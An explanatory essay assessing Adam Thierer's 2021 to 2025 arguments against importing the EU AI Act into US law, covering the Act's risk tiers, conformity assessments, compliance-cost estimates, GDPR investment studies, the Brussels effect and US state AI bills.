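# Adam Thierer's warnings against importing the EU AI Act's model into US law

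## What European law was Thierer warning about, and what did he want instead?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It gives companies and public bodies that build or use AI duties that depend on the risk of each use. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argued from 2021 to 2025 that the United States should not copy it. He first wrote opinion articles about the European proposal, then testified against state bills he considered imitations of it, and finally asked Congress to override state AI laws.

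Thierer already had a settled preference for light regulation when he came to the European law. He wrote the earliest of these pieces as a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and had previously worked at the libertarian Cato Institute and the conservative Heritage Foundation. By February 2023, the date of the first R Street publication in his own list of his AI writings, he had moved to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. *Comments of the R Street Institute*, his 2023 filing with a federal agency, describes the institute as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and adds that he had recently sat on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby.

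### The law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. According to the chronology in European Sources Online, the member states' governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the agreed text in March 2024 and the governments followed in May. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thierer's articles of 2021 and 2022 therefore addressed a draft, and some of what he criticised changed before the Act became law.

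The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans a short list of uses. A company may not sell a system that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits their age or disability, scores them on their social behaviour, or builds a face database by scraping pictures from the internet. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

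The Act imposes its heaviest continuing duties for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the system to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign someone competent to oversee it.

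Transparency duties also apply to some lower-risk systems. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image, sound and text generators must mark the output as artificial. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which other products run. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. Legislators added this chapter during the negotiations, after the Commission's 2021 proposal. Most other AI, such as spam filters, has hardly any duties attached to it under the Act.

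The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), and the same maximum applies to developers of general-purpose models. Thierer called the fines "steep" in 2022, a fair description of both the draft at the time and the final law. The draft set the top tier at €30 million or 6% and the middle tier at €20 million or 4%, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022). Legislators later raised the top tier and lowered the middle one.

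He was less accurate about who would impose the fines. In the same 2022 article, he wrote that a new bureaucracy, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, would enforce the rules. The Board, made up of member state representatives, issues opinions and recommendations and helps national regulators coordinate, but it cannot investigate or fine companies. The 2021 draft had already given it an advisory role. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, and the AI Office inside the Commission enforces those for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment extended the Office's remit to some of the systems built on those models.

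It is unclear whether the mistake makes Europe look better. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the power to enforce the bans as "highly scattered and decentralized", with several authorities sharing the work even within one country. A company might well prefer to deal with a single board. But the same review found that no authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect.

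### Conformity assessment and the "permission slips"

In 2022, Thierer criticized the Act's "prior conformity assessments" as "like permission slips for algorithmic innovators". A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must complete it before putting the system on the EU market. Whether Thierer's comparison is accurate depends on who carries out the check, which varies by type of system.

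For the seven Annex III headings other than biometrics, which cover products such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure based on "internal control" with no outside body involved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) satisfies the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and then verifies that the system's design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

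Providers of biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission itself. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Under the procedure in the Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessor examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality system after approving it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead. The term "permission slip" is close to literal for systems that need this outside assessment.

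AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's safety law. A medical device maker that needed an outside assessor before the Act still needs one, and the assessor now also checks the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes explicit that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to seek outside assessment. It also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

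So the phrase accurately describes only a minority of the high-risk categories, and not the ones that dominate the American debate, especially hiring and lending. The 2021 draft drew essentially the same line, so later changes to the law do not explain Thierer's error. His point about timing still holds, because even a provider that assesses itself must finish the work before its first sale, and faces a fine if a regulator later finds the work inadequate. It must also repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification" unless it planned and documented the change at the start, which is awkward for software makers who often cannot predict what they will change. The Commission also has the power to move the self-assessed categories to outside assessment. A provider that needs no licensing authority's approval may therefore still have to do a good deal of work that an American competitor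 selling only at home does not.

### Thierer's alternative

The dispute is about this difference in timing. Ex ante regulation sets rules a company must meet before it releases a product, while ex post regulation imposes liability and penalties after harm occurs. The Act's high-risk chapter is mainly ex ante, and Thierer wanted the United States to rely on ex post law wherever it could.

Thierer prefers permissionless innovation to the precautionary principle as the default for new technology. Under the precautionary principle, government may restrict a technology until its makers have addressed the risks, even without proof of harm. Under permissionless innovation, companies may release new products without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. AI entrepreneurs are then "innocent until proven guilty", as Thierer (2023) wrote in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*.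 The Act is precautionary about the uses it lists but leaves most others alone.

In a 2021 essay on AI policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, Thierer traced his default to the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which asked the private sector to lead and government to avoid undue restrictions. He argued that both presidents extended that "light-touch" approach to AI. Much of what he recommended was therefore already US policy, and he complained that this might change.

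Thierer (2023) gave his fullest account of how AI could be governed without a general AI statute in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2023. He starts from what scholars call the pacing problem: technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules, so a detailed rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. He would rely instead on soft law, meaning standards, codes of practice and guidance that set expectations but that government does not directly enforce. Two federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, would bring companies, academics and campaigners together to write and revise them.

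Thierer argues that existing law can still hold companies accountable if they ignore voluntary standards. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims that an algorithm is safe and fair. Civil rights statutes forbid discrimination in employment, housing and credit whether a person or a program makes the decision. Courts can apply product liability and negligence law to software, as they have to earlier technologies, and several agencies can recall dangerous products. He cites Tesla, which in February 2023 recalled its "Full Self-Driving" software in some 362,000 vehicles and fixed it with an over-the-air update.

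His main case study is also about cars. In 2016 the federal road safety agency considered requiring its approval before any highly automated vehicle went on sale, with aircraft certification as a possible model. The agency noted that aircraft certification typically takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 took 200,000 hours of staff time over eight years. The Department of Transportation moved away from the idea and issued guidance in numbered versions, like software. Thierer argued that years of delay would have led to more deaths, since most experts expected automated driving to make roads safer.

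The example suits his side, perhaps too well, because crashes are visible, the police record them, and a specialised agency with recall powers investigates. A job applicant screened out by a program usually does not know that a program was involved, let alone that it treated her differently from others, so a remedy that relies on victims to complain works badly. Documentation and logging duties of the European kind produce, in advance, the evidence she would need. Thierer can answer that agencies and state attorneys general may investigate without a complaint, and he supports voluntary audits. But the case for some ex ante duty is hardest to dismiss for hidden harms like this, which arise in the uses that Annex III lists.

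Thierer opposed American proposals for mandatory algorithmic audits. He compared them to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires environmental impact statements for major federal actions. Those statements were sometimes fewer than ten pages at first, but now average more than 600 and take four and a half years. This history is a useful warning about how paperwork grows, but it applies poorly to the EU's internal control procedure, where a provider assesses its own product and no agency has to complete a study before the sale can proceed.

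Thierer accepted that some ex ante constraints "may eventually become more necessary" and that Congress could amend existing statutes if novel or persistent problems developed. He also thought government's own use of algorithms calls for closer oversight, because government has coercive powers that companies lack. He agreed with two ideas behind precautionary proposals, saying it was wise to build good practice into design and to keep humans "in the loop". He differed from the Act on the burden of proof. The Act sets rules for whole categories of use based on foreseeable risk, whereas he would wait for harm that existing law had failed to handle.

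### The Brussels effect

A European law could affect Americans even if no American legislature acted. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book of the same name. In what she calls the de facto Brussels effect, a global company that must meet EU rules in Europe finds it cheaper to run one product or policy everywhere, so customers in Ohio get the European version though no Ohio law requires it. In the de jure Brussels effect, governments elsewhere adopt European-style laws. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company already paying to comply has a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, where it will burden competitors that don't export.

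Bradford gives five conditions for an EU rule to spread through companies. The EU market must be too large to abandon. The EU must have the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules. It must choose strict rules, because a product that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the looser ones too. The rule must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers living in Europe, rather than to capital, which can. And the company's conduct must be indivisible, meaning that it cannot, for legal, technical or economic reasons, keep one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

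The EU AI Act meets some of these conditions better than others. The EU market is large, and the Act's strict rules bind anyone who sells there, wherever they are based. Enforcement capacity is more doubtful, because standards and national authorities are both running late. Divisibility depends on the product. Hardly any developer will train a second general-purpose model just for Europe, so duties that affect training are likely to shape the models sold elsewhere too. But a vendor of hiring software can document and register the version it sells in Germany without doing either for the version it sells in Ohio.

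Thierer's appeals to American lawmakers mostly concerned the de jure route, which they control. A state legislature can decline to copy a European statute, but it cannot easily stop a company from deciding that following one set of rules is cheaper than following two.

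## Did Thierer show that European regulation holds back technology?

Thierer's first argument against copying the Act was economic. He held that Europe had already tried this kind of regulation on the internet and had lost the industry as a result. He made the case in two opinion articles for the Washington newspaper The Hill, *A global clash of visions* (May 2021) and *Why is the US following the EU's lead on artificial intelligence regulation?* (July 2022). A longer essay followed in August 2022 on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

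1. Europe has regulated data early and heavily, beginning in the mid-1990s.
2. Europe has produced no technology company on the scale of Google or Amazon.
3. The regulation caused the failure.
4. The AI Act applies the same method to AI.
5. Therefore the United States should not adopt it.

Thierer's argument depends on the claim that Europe's data protection rules kept it from producing a company like Google, and on how closely the AI Act resembles those rules. Few people dispute that Europe regulated data early or that it has no such company. The EU adopted its first general data protection law in 1995 and replaced it with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

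### Evidence of a gap

Thierer took his AI figures from Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticised the draft Act. Only five of the 100 most promising AI startups were based in Europe. Private investors put $4 billion into European AI startups in 2020, against $36 billion in the United States and $25 billion in China. The August essay added figures from the internet era. A KPMG ranking of public internet companies for 2015 included none from Europe, and the EU had 9% of the world's startups valued at $1 billion or more, while the United States had half.

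These numbers establish that Europe was behind. The AI Act cannot have been the reason, since it was still a draft.

Thierer also cited a 2022 survey by the Coalition for a Digital Economy (Coadec), a British startup lobby, of its members. Of those who answered, 76% said their business model would suffer or become infeasible if Britain followed the EU in making AI developers liable. The same share doubted whether they could make their datasets "free of errors", as the draft Act required. A lobby group's survey of its members about a hypothetical law is weak evidence of what the law would do. But the complaint about datasets was fair, and the final Act requires only that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

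The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small digital firms, told the Commission that the cost of conformity assessments would "likely push SMEs out of the market". It argued that small firms sell in a global market and cannot pass the cost on to customers. The Alliance also called for an industrial strategy to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign digital infrastructure, and nearly a hundred industry leaders backed that call in March 2025, according to Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe.

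Mislav Malenica, founder of the AI company Mindsmiths, impressed Thierer more than any other witness. Malenica told a forum that an earlier startup of his had spent half its investment capital on regulatory compliance, and that most venture capitalists would not support a launch in Europe. He believed that talent and funding follow opportunity, which regulation had removed. This would explain how regulation holds back technology, as Thierer argues, but Malenica was describing a virtual currency business, which may be a poor guide to the costs of an AI firm.

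### The compliance-cost figure

Thierer also wrote in the July 2022 article that, according to "the EU itself", the quality management system required by the Act would alone cost a company roughly $193,000 to $330,000 upfront and $71,400 a year to maintain.

The figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared before the Commission proposed the Act. They are in euros, but the slip barely matters because a euro was worth almost exactly a dollar in July 2022. What the sum covers and who would pay it matter more.

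The contractors based the estimate on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. He described a 100-employee firm that has no quality management system and brings one medical device to the EU market. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the contractors' workshop thought his numbers were the most realistic available. The upfront cost breaks down as follows.

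| Item | Cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | 80,100–160,100 |
| Training staff | 1,600 |
| Outside audit of the quality system | 32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up an information security system | 30,000 |
| Outside audit of the security system | 32,550 |
| Documenting the quality system | 3,200 |
| Documenting the product | 10,000–30,000 |
| Outside review of the product documents | 3,000–7,500 |
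| **Total** | **193,000–330,050** |

Setting up the quality management system is therefore less than half the bill. Outside auditors and reviewers account for about a third, between €68,100 and €105,150. A company that makes hiring software would not owe those fees under the Act, because it may assess its own product. The yearly €71,400 covers a €9,000 audit and the wages of one full-time employee who maintains the system. A firm that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 upfront.

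CEPS had explained most of this before Thierer wrote. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller had used the same study to claim that a small firm would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It said that Mueller had probably added a year's maintenance to the top of the range, and had applied the study's 17% compliance overhead to all AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. CEPS stressed that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, that only a firm without one pays the full amount, and that later products cost less. Ten months later, Thierer gave the study's actual range, which was more careful than Mueller's figure, but he omitted all of these qualifications.

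It also did not quite come from the EU itself. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said they had left the quality system out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI already had one, and that including it would be "misleading".

The Commission's explanation is doubtful for startups, the firms Thierer had in mind. The contractors observed that many software-only companies were having to certify a quality system for the first time under the EU's medical device rules. They also assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs would be the same whatever the firm's size. On that assumption, a company with no system would pay at least €4,300 per employee in the first year if it had 50 people, and about €2,600 if it had 100. The contractors warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market. Some of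 their inputs were also low. Most experts at the workshop thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was unrealistic for AI specialists, and the estimate left out the cost of the delay before a product could go on sale. A later analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gave similar amounts, €301,200 for small and medium-sized firms, or €229,444 if they used publicly supported testing and advice centres. Thierer described the figure loosely, but it reflects a real burden on small companies that don't already have a quality system.

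### What the data protection studies found

The best evidence that European rules have reduced innovation comes from economists who studied the GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in EU technology firms with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, excludes any fall in investment that all the regions shared and isolates the additional fall in Europe. The deal records came from the databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

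The number of deals EU ventures closed and the money they raised fell relative to their foreign counterparts, and the effect was largest for new firms, firms that work with data and firms that sell to consumers. A privacy law would be expected to affect those firms most, which makes coincidence less likely. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because if an investor moves money from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two grows by more than Berlin has lost. Thierer would count such a move in his favour, since he wrote in 2021 of "innovation arbitrage", by which talent and money go to the country with the best rules. The study covers only the short run, so it does not show whether European investment later recovered.

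In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Apps also became less intrusive, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes. Thierer's articles leave out this effect, which was the purpose of the law.

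A reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), disputes the causal claim. It points out that the number of apps did not decline in a pattern that clearly fits the GDPR, that downloads rose by about 16% between late 2017 and late 2018, and that most app revenue comes from countries where the GDPR does not apply. The point about downloads is weaker than it looks, because downloads of surviving apps can rise while fewer new ones appear. The point about timing is more damaging, because Janßen and colleagues had treated the spike in exits when the law took effect as evidence that the law caused it. The venture capital study provides stronger evidence because it has a comparison group.

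Even if both studies are right, they concern a law that took effect in 2018. Microsoft and Apple date from the 1970s, Amazon and Google from the 1990s, and Thierer's KPMG ranking ends in 2015. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) reports that venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States in 2016. To explain Europe's lack of technology giants, Thierer has to show that the older data rules caused it, and he offers little evidence beyond the order of events.

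### Other explanations for the gap

Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", answered this kind of argument in a 2024 law review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. She attributes Europe's lag mainly to four other causes. The single market is still fragmented, so a startup expanding into another member state faces new laws and languages, while an American startup has a huge home market from the start. European capital markets are shallow, so growing firms struggle to find investors willing to take large risks. Harsh bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail. And the United States has been far better at attracting skilled migrants, many of whom started its leading companies.

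Other European analysts agree with her about which causes matter most. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites her for the view that regulation plays a much smaller part in Europe's weak growth than other factors do. Csernatoni likewise treats fragmented markets, cautious investors and reliance on foreign cloud companies as more important causes than regulation.

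Thierer had named two of Bradford's four causes himself. His 2021 article credits American success to light regulation, openness to immigration, and robust venture capital markets. But he wrote that venture capital grew because investors noticed the other two. He and Bradford therefore agree that American startups had more money but disagree about why.

In his August essay, Thierer remarked that Estonia and Sweden were the only European countries with as much venture investment per head as the United States, and that no other had even half the US level. Both are EU members with the same data protection law as Italy and France, so something else must explain why Sweden attracts more investment per head than Italy. EU law could still depress investment in all of these countries, as the GDPR study suggests it did. Csernatoni considers the rules a secondary problem but concedes that Europe's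 reputation for strict regulation deters founders and investors before they begin.

Regulation was probably one cause among several, and the articles don't show that it was the main one. In The Hill, Thierer wrote that Europe lacked technology giants "as a result of all the red tape", while in the essay he wrote that excessive regulation played "a fairly significant role". The second claim is much easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion about America. If capital, migration and a large home market explain most of America's lead, the United States could adopt some of the Act's duties and keep most of that lead. Thierer could still reply that a country should avoid even a secondary harm if it gets little in return.

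### Is the AI Act another GDPR?

The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, but the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk under the AI Act, as CEPS pointed out. A cost that fell on nearly every internet startup under the GDPR would therefore fall on a minority of AI startups under the Act.

The GDPR and the AI Act are more alike in how authorities enforce them. National regulators have interpreted the GDPR differently, and Meyers warns that the same could happen with the AI Act, because it also relies on a network of national bodies with different specialisms. He adds that technology companies have sometimes delayed AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act.

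Uncertainty about the law can keep a product out of a market even where the law allows it. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a 2025 blog article, describes an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each pupil. He refused to enter the European market because he believed the product would soon be illegal there. The Italian legal scholar Nicoletta Rangone explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that the Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions but permits software that adapts to a pupil's results, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. If a company stays out of Europe rather than pay a lawyer to check the rules, European pupils still lose the product.

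### Europe's own reassessment

In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a diagnosis similar to Thierer's in a report on competitiveness for the European Commission. The report found that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Csernatoni quotes its figures for AI venture capital in 2023, which were $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States, nearly the same ratio as in Thierer's numbers for 2020. Draghi blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation for much of the problem, but he also called for investment in computing, networks and skills.

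Draghi went further in a September 2025 speech, proposing to suspend the Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. He said that implementation should be based on "ex post evaluation" of models' real capabilities and demonstrated risks. That is close to Thierer's position. The same month, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, told a Swiss newspaper that he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all and thought it would have been better to close specific legal gaps.

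The European Union's legislators did less than either man wanted. The Commission proposed a set of amendments in November 2025, and they became law on 27 July 2026. In the preamble, legislators acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They postponed the high-risk duties and eased several of them. The original Act let only microenterprises set up a simplified quality management system, and the amendments extend this to all small and medium-sized firms. Cobbaert's imaginary company of 100 people, the source of Thierer's figure, would now normally qualify. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A component that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The amendments also move AI in machinery to the machinery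 industry's own safety law.

Legislators kept or expanded other parts of the Act. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot took effect on schedule in August 2026. Legislators also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration requirement for some systems that are exempt from the high-risk label because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Rangone objected that such systems can still affect people's rights, for instance by selecting taxpayers for investigation. The final text keeps the requirement in a shorter form.

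In the amendment, the legislators conceded Thierer's point about cost, especially for small firms, but not his point about method, since providers of high-risk systems will still have to meet the requirements before they sell them. The legislators blamed the excess burden on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time, which is a failure of execution. Thierer could fairly answer that late standards are to be expected given the pacing problem, because the rules arrived before anyone had worked out how to follow them.

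Thierer's forecast that the Act would drive out Europe's AI companies remains untested, because its duties for high-risk AI systems do not begin until December 2027. Investment figures from before then may understate the effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the GDPR harmed investment considerably less in the two years between its adoption and the date it began to apply than it did afterwards.

In a 2026 study summarised by the University of Exeter, the academics Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein call the EU's framework too rigid to absorb rapid technical change and describe the recent amendments as a "partial retreat". They prefer the American approach, in which individual states regulate one sector at a time and can copy what has worked in other states. Thierer, however, had by then spent several years testifying against state AI bills.

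## Were the American state bills copies of the EU AI Act?

In August 2022, Thierer thought the European law might help the United States. He wrote on the Technology Liberation Front that Europe was "doing the U.S. another favor" by hobbling its own AI firms, and that some of its best people might move to America to build their companies. He also called this dismal news, because he does not see innovation as a contest that only one country can win, but the damage he described fell mostly on Europeans.

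By September 2024, soon after the Act entered into force, Thierer was warning of damage to American firms. In an article for The Hill, *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*, he wrote that American AI developers "risk getting pinched between bureaucratic claws in Brussels and Sacramento". His main evidence was the office that the EU had opened in San Francisco in 2022. Its head, Gerard de Graaf, had said of American technology firms that "the name of the game is compliance", and the office was hiring someone to monitor generative AI developers' compliance with the Act. Thierer also cited a letter in which the European commissioner Thierry Breton threatened Elon Musk with legal consequences over a live interview with Donald Trump. That letter was about harmful content on a social network, which falls under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act.

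An office that tells companies what they must do to sell in Europe is fairly ordinary. It would matter more if European officials were also encouraging American legislators to copy their rules. Thierer's only evidence of this was that the California state senator Scott Wiener welcomed the EU office to San Francisco and later sponsored an AI bill, SB 1047. A CalMatters report, carried by the local site Piedmont Exedra, provides better evidence. De Graaf travelled to Sacramento to meet several lawmakers working on AI, including one who had written a bill on automated discrimination, and he said that California could become the standard-bearer for AI regulation in the United States. So European officials did hope that California would legislate, but neither article gives an example of their changing the text of a bill.

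### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a poor example of the EU model. According to the legal website Lawfare, it aimed to stop models above a certain level of computing power from causing "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and made their developers liable. The EU Act's high-risk duties depend on a system's use, regardless of its size, so they apply even to a small program that screens job applicants.

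Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 within days of Thierer's article. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. The EU AI Act's high-risk chapter uses similar criteria, so Newsom was in effect faulting the bill for not being enough like the Act.

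SB 1047 is closer to the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which also uses computing power to identify the most powerful ones. ECIPE's *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a paper from a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, calls the bill a precautionary measure against extreme risks, which is fair. Thierer was therefore right that the bill and the Act both take a precautionary approach, but his phrase "EU-style bureaucratic controls" overstates the resemblance.

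The AI industry was split over the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom later signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires developers of advanced models to disclose information about them.

### The discrimination bills

Thierer had a stronger case against a group of state bills on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the first, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, meaning systems that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator in Texas, drafted a similar bill in late 2024, and Virginia legislators introduced another, HB 2094, in January 2025.

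In an R Street Institute analysis, Thierer pointed out that the Texas draft, like the Act, had a long list of high-risk uses and made companies do paperwork before anyone had shown harm. Developers would have had to write "High-Risk Reports" on their systems. Deployers would have had to assess a system's impact before launching it and again after modifying it, with a further review every year. The draft also banned social scoring, as the Act does.

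Thierer likened the impact assessments to the EU's conformity assessments, but an impact assessment describes how an organisation will use a system and whom it might hurt, while a conformity assessment establishes whether the product meets legal requirements. The Act also requires an impact assessment, on fundamental rights, but only from some deployers.

Thierer attributed the similarities among the state bills to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum coordinated. More than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states had joined the group, and Capriglione sat on its steering committee. After the Virginia bill failed, Thierer wrote in another R Street Institute commentary that "copycat bills" were pending in about a dozen states.

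The working group shows that the states copied one another, but not that they copied the EU. Thierer's account of the EU's influence changed. In January 2025 he told a Virginia House subcommittee that HB 2094 was "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy" (*R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, 2025). Two months later he wrote that such bills "meld elements" of the Act with the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The later account is easier to believe, because the bills' central concern, unlawful discrimination against protected groups, comes from American civil rights law.

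Thierer also warned in his testimony of a "highly politicized permitting process". The bill, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), would not have required permits. Companies would have written their own assessments, and the attorney general could have asked for them in an investigation.

The policy analyst Dean Ball made the textual case more carefully in February 2025, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was not wholly independent of Thierer, who had cited an earlier article of his as evidence that states were imitating Europe. Ball compared the text of the Act with that of Virginia's bill. The Act says that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment.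 Virginia's bill had the same four exclusions in nearly the same words. Ball also compared the two kinds of impact assessment, which overlap in substance although the wording differs. He concluded that the bills imported major parts of the Act and called this "a fact". The Future of Privacy Forum denied any part in coordinating the bills.

Ball was less reliable on cost. He treated CEPS's 17% figure as a possible addition to "any corporate spending on AI", a reading CEPS had rejected in 2021. He gave 5% to 15% as the more normal burden, but that range looks like the Commission's estimate of the share of systems that would be high-risk, not an estimate of cost. He also wrote that Virginia's bill let anyone sue, but the bill's text in AGORA expressly rules out private lawsuits.

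### Caroli's reply

Laura Caroli responded to R Street's claim by name in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and called the similarities to the EU AI Act superficial. She had worked on the Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, so she knew the text unusually well and had some stake in its reputation.

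Caroli accepts that Virginia borrowed from the EU AI Act, listing the four exclusions and the rules for marking AI-generated content, where she thinks the drafters "clearly appear to have cribbed" from it. The definition of a general-purpose model also matches. Other resemblances have a different source. Both texts took their definition of AI from the OECD, whose members had approved it with the first Trump administration's support. The term "consequential decision" echoes the EU's GDPR, and the Act's negotiators considered the idea but left it out. This last finding partly supports Thierer's argument, since he objected to European technology law in general, but it weakens the claim that the AI Act was the template.

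Caroli's main argument is that the Act requires more than Virginia's bill did. The Act is a product safety law, so a company with ten high-risk systems must make all ten meet its technical requirements. Virginia's bill regulated the conduct of organisations and set no technical requirements for their products. Caroli counts nine requirements for each system under the Act, plus ten obligations for its provider and four for its deployer. In Virginia's bill she counts two obligations for developers and three for deployers. The bill also presumed that a company complied if it followed a recognised industry standard, which in Europe would cover very little of the Act. Breaches of the Act's high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million, while Virginia's bill set fines of $1,000 to $10,000 for wilful violations and up to $1,000 for others.

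One of her comparisons makes the two laws' lists of high-risk uses look more different than they are. She counts nine such uses in Virginia's bill and more than 40 in the Act, but Virginia's nine are broad headings, such as housing or access to employment, and the Act groups its 40 under eight headings of similar breadth. The Virginia bill's narrower scope comes more from its omission of the Act's bans, its long list of regulated products, and nearly all use by public bodies.

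Caroli concedes two points to the critics. First, the bill dropped the OECD's reference to autonomy and adaptiveness, so it might have covered decades-old software that the Act does not. That risk was real but smaller than she suggests, because the bill covered only systems based on machine learning, not hand-written rules. Second, she faults the bill for putting more of the burden on deployers, who are often small and know less about AI than the firms that sell it to them. Her example is a public school struggling through a fifty-page technical standard. The bill exempted government bodies, but a small private clinic or letting agency could have had the same trouble.

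### A hiring tool under both texts

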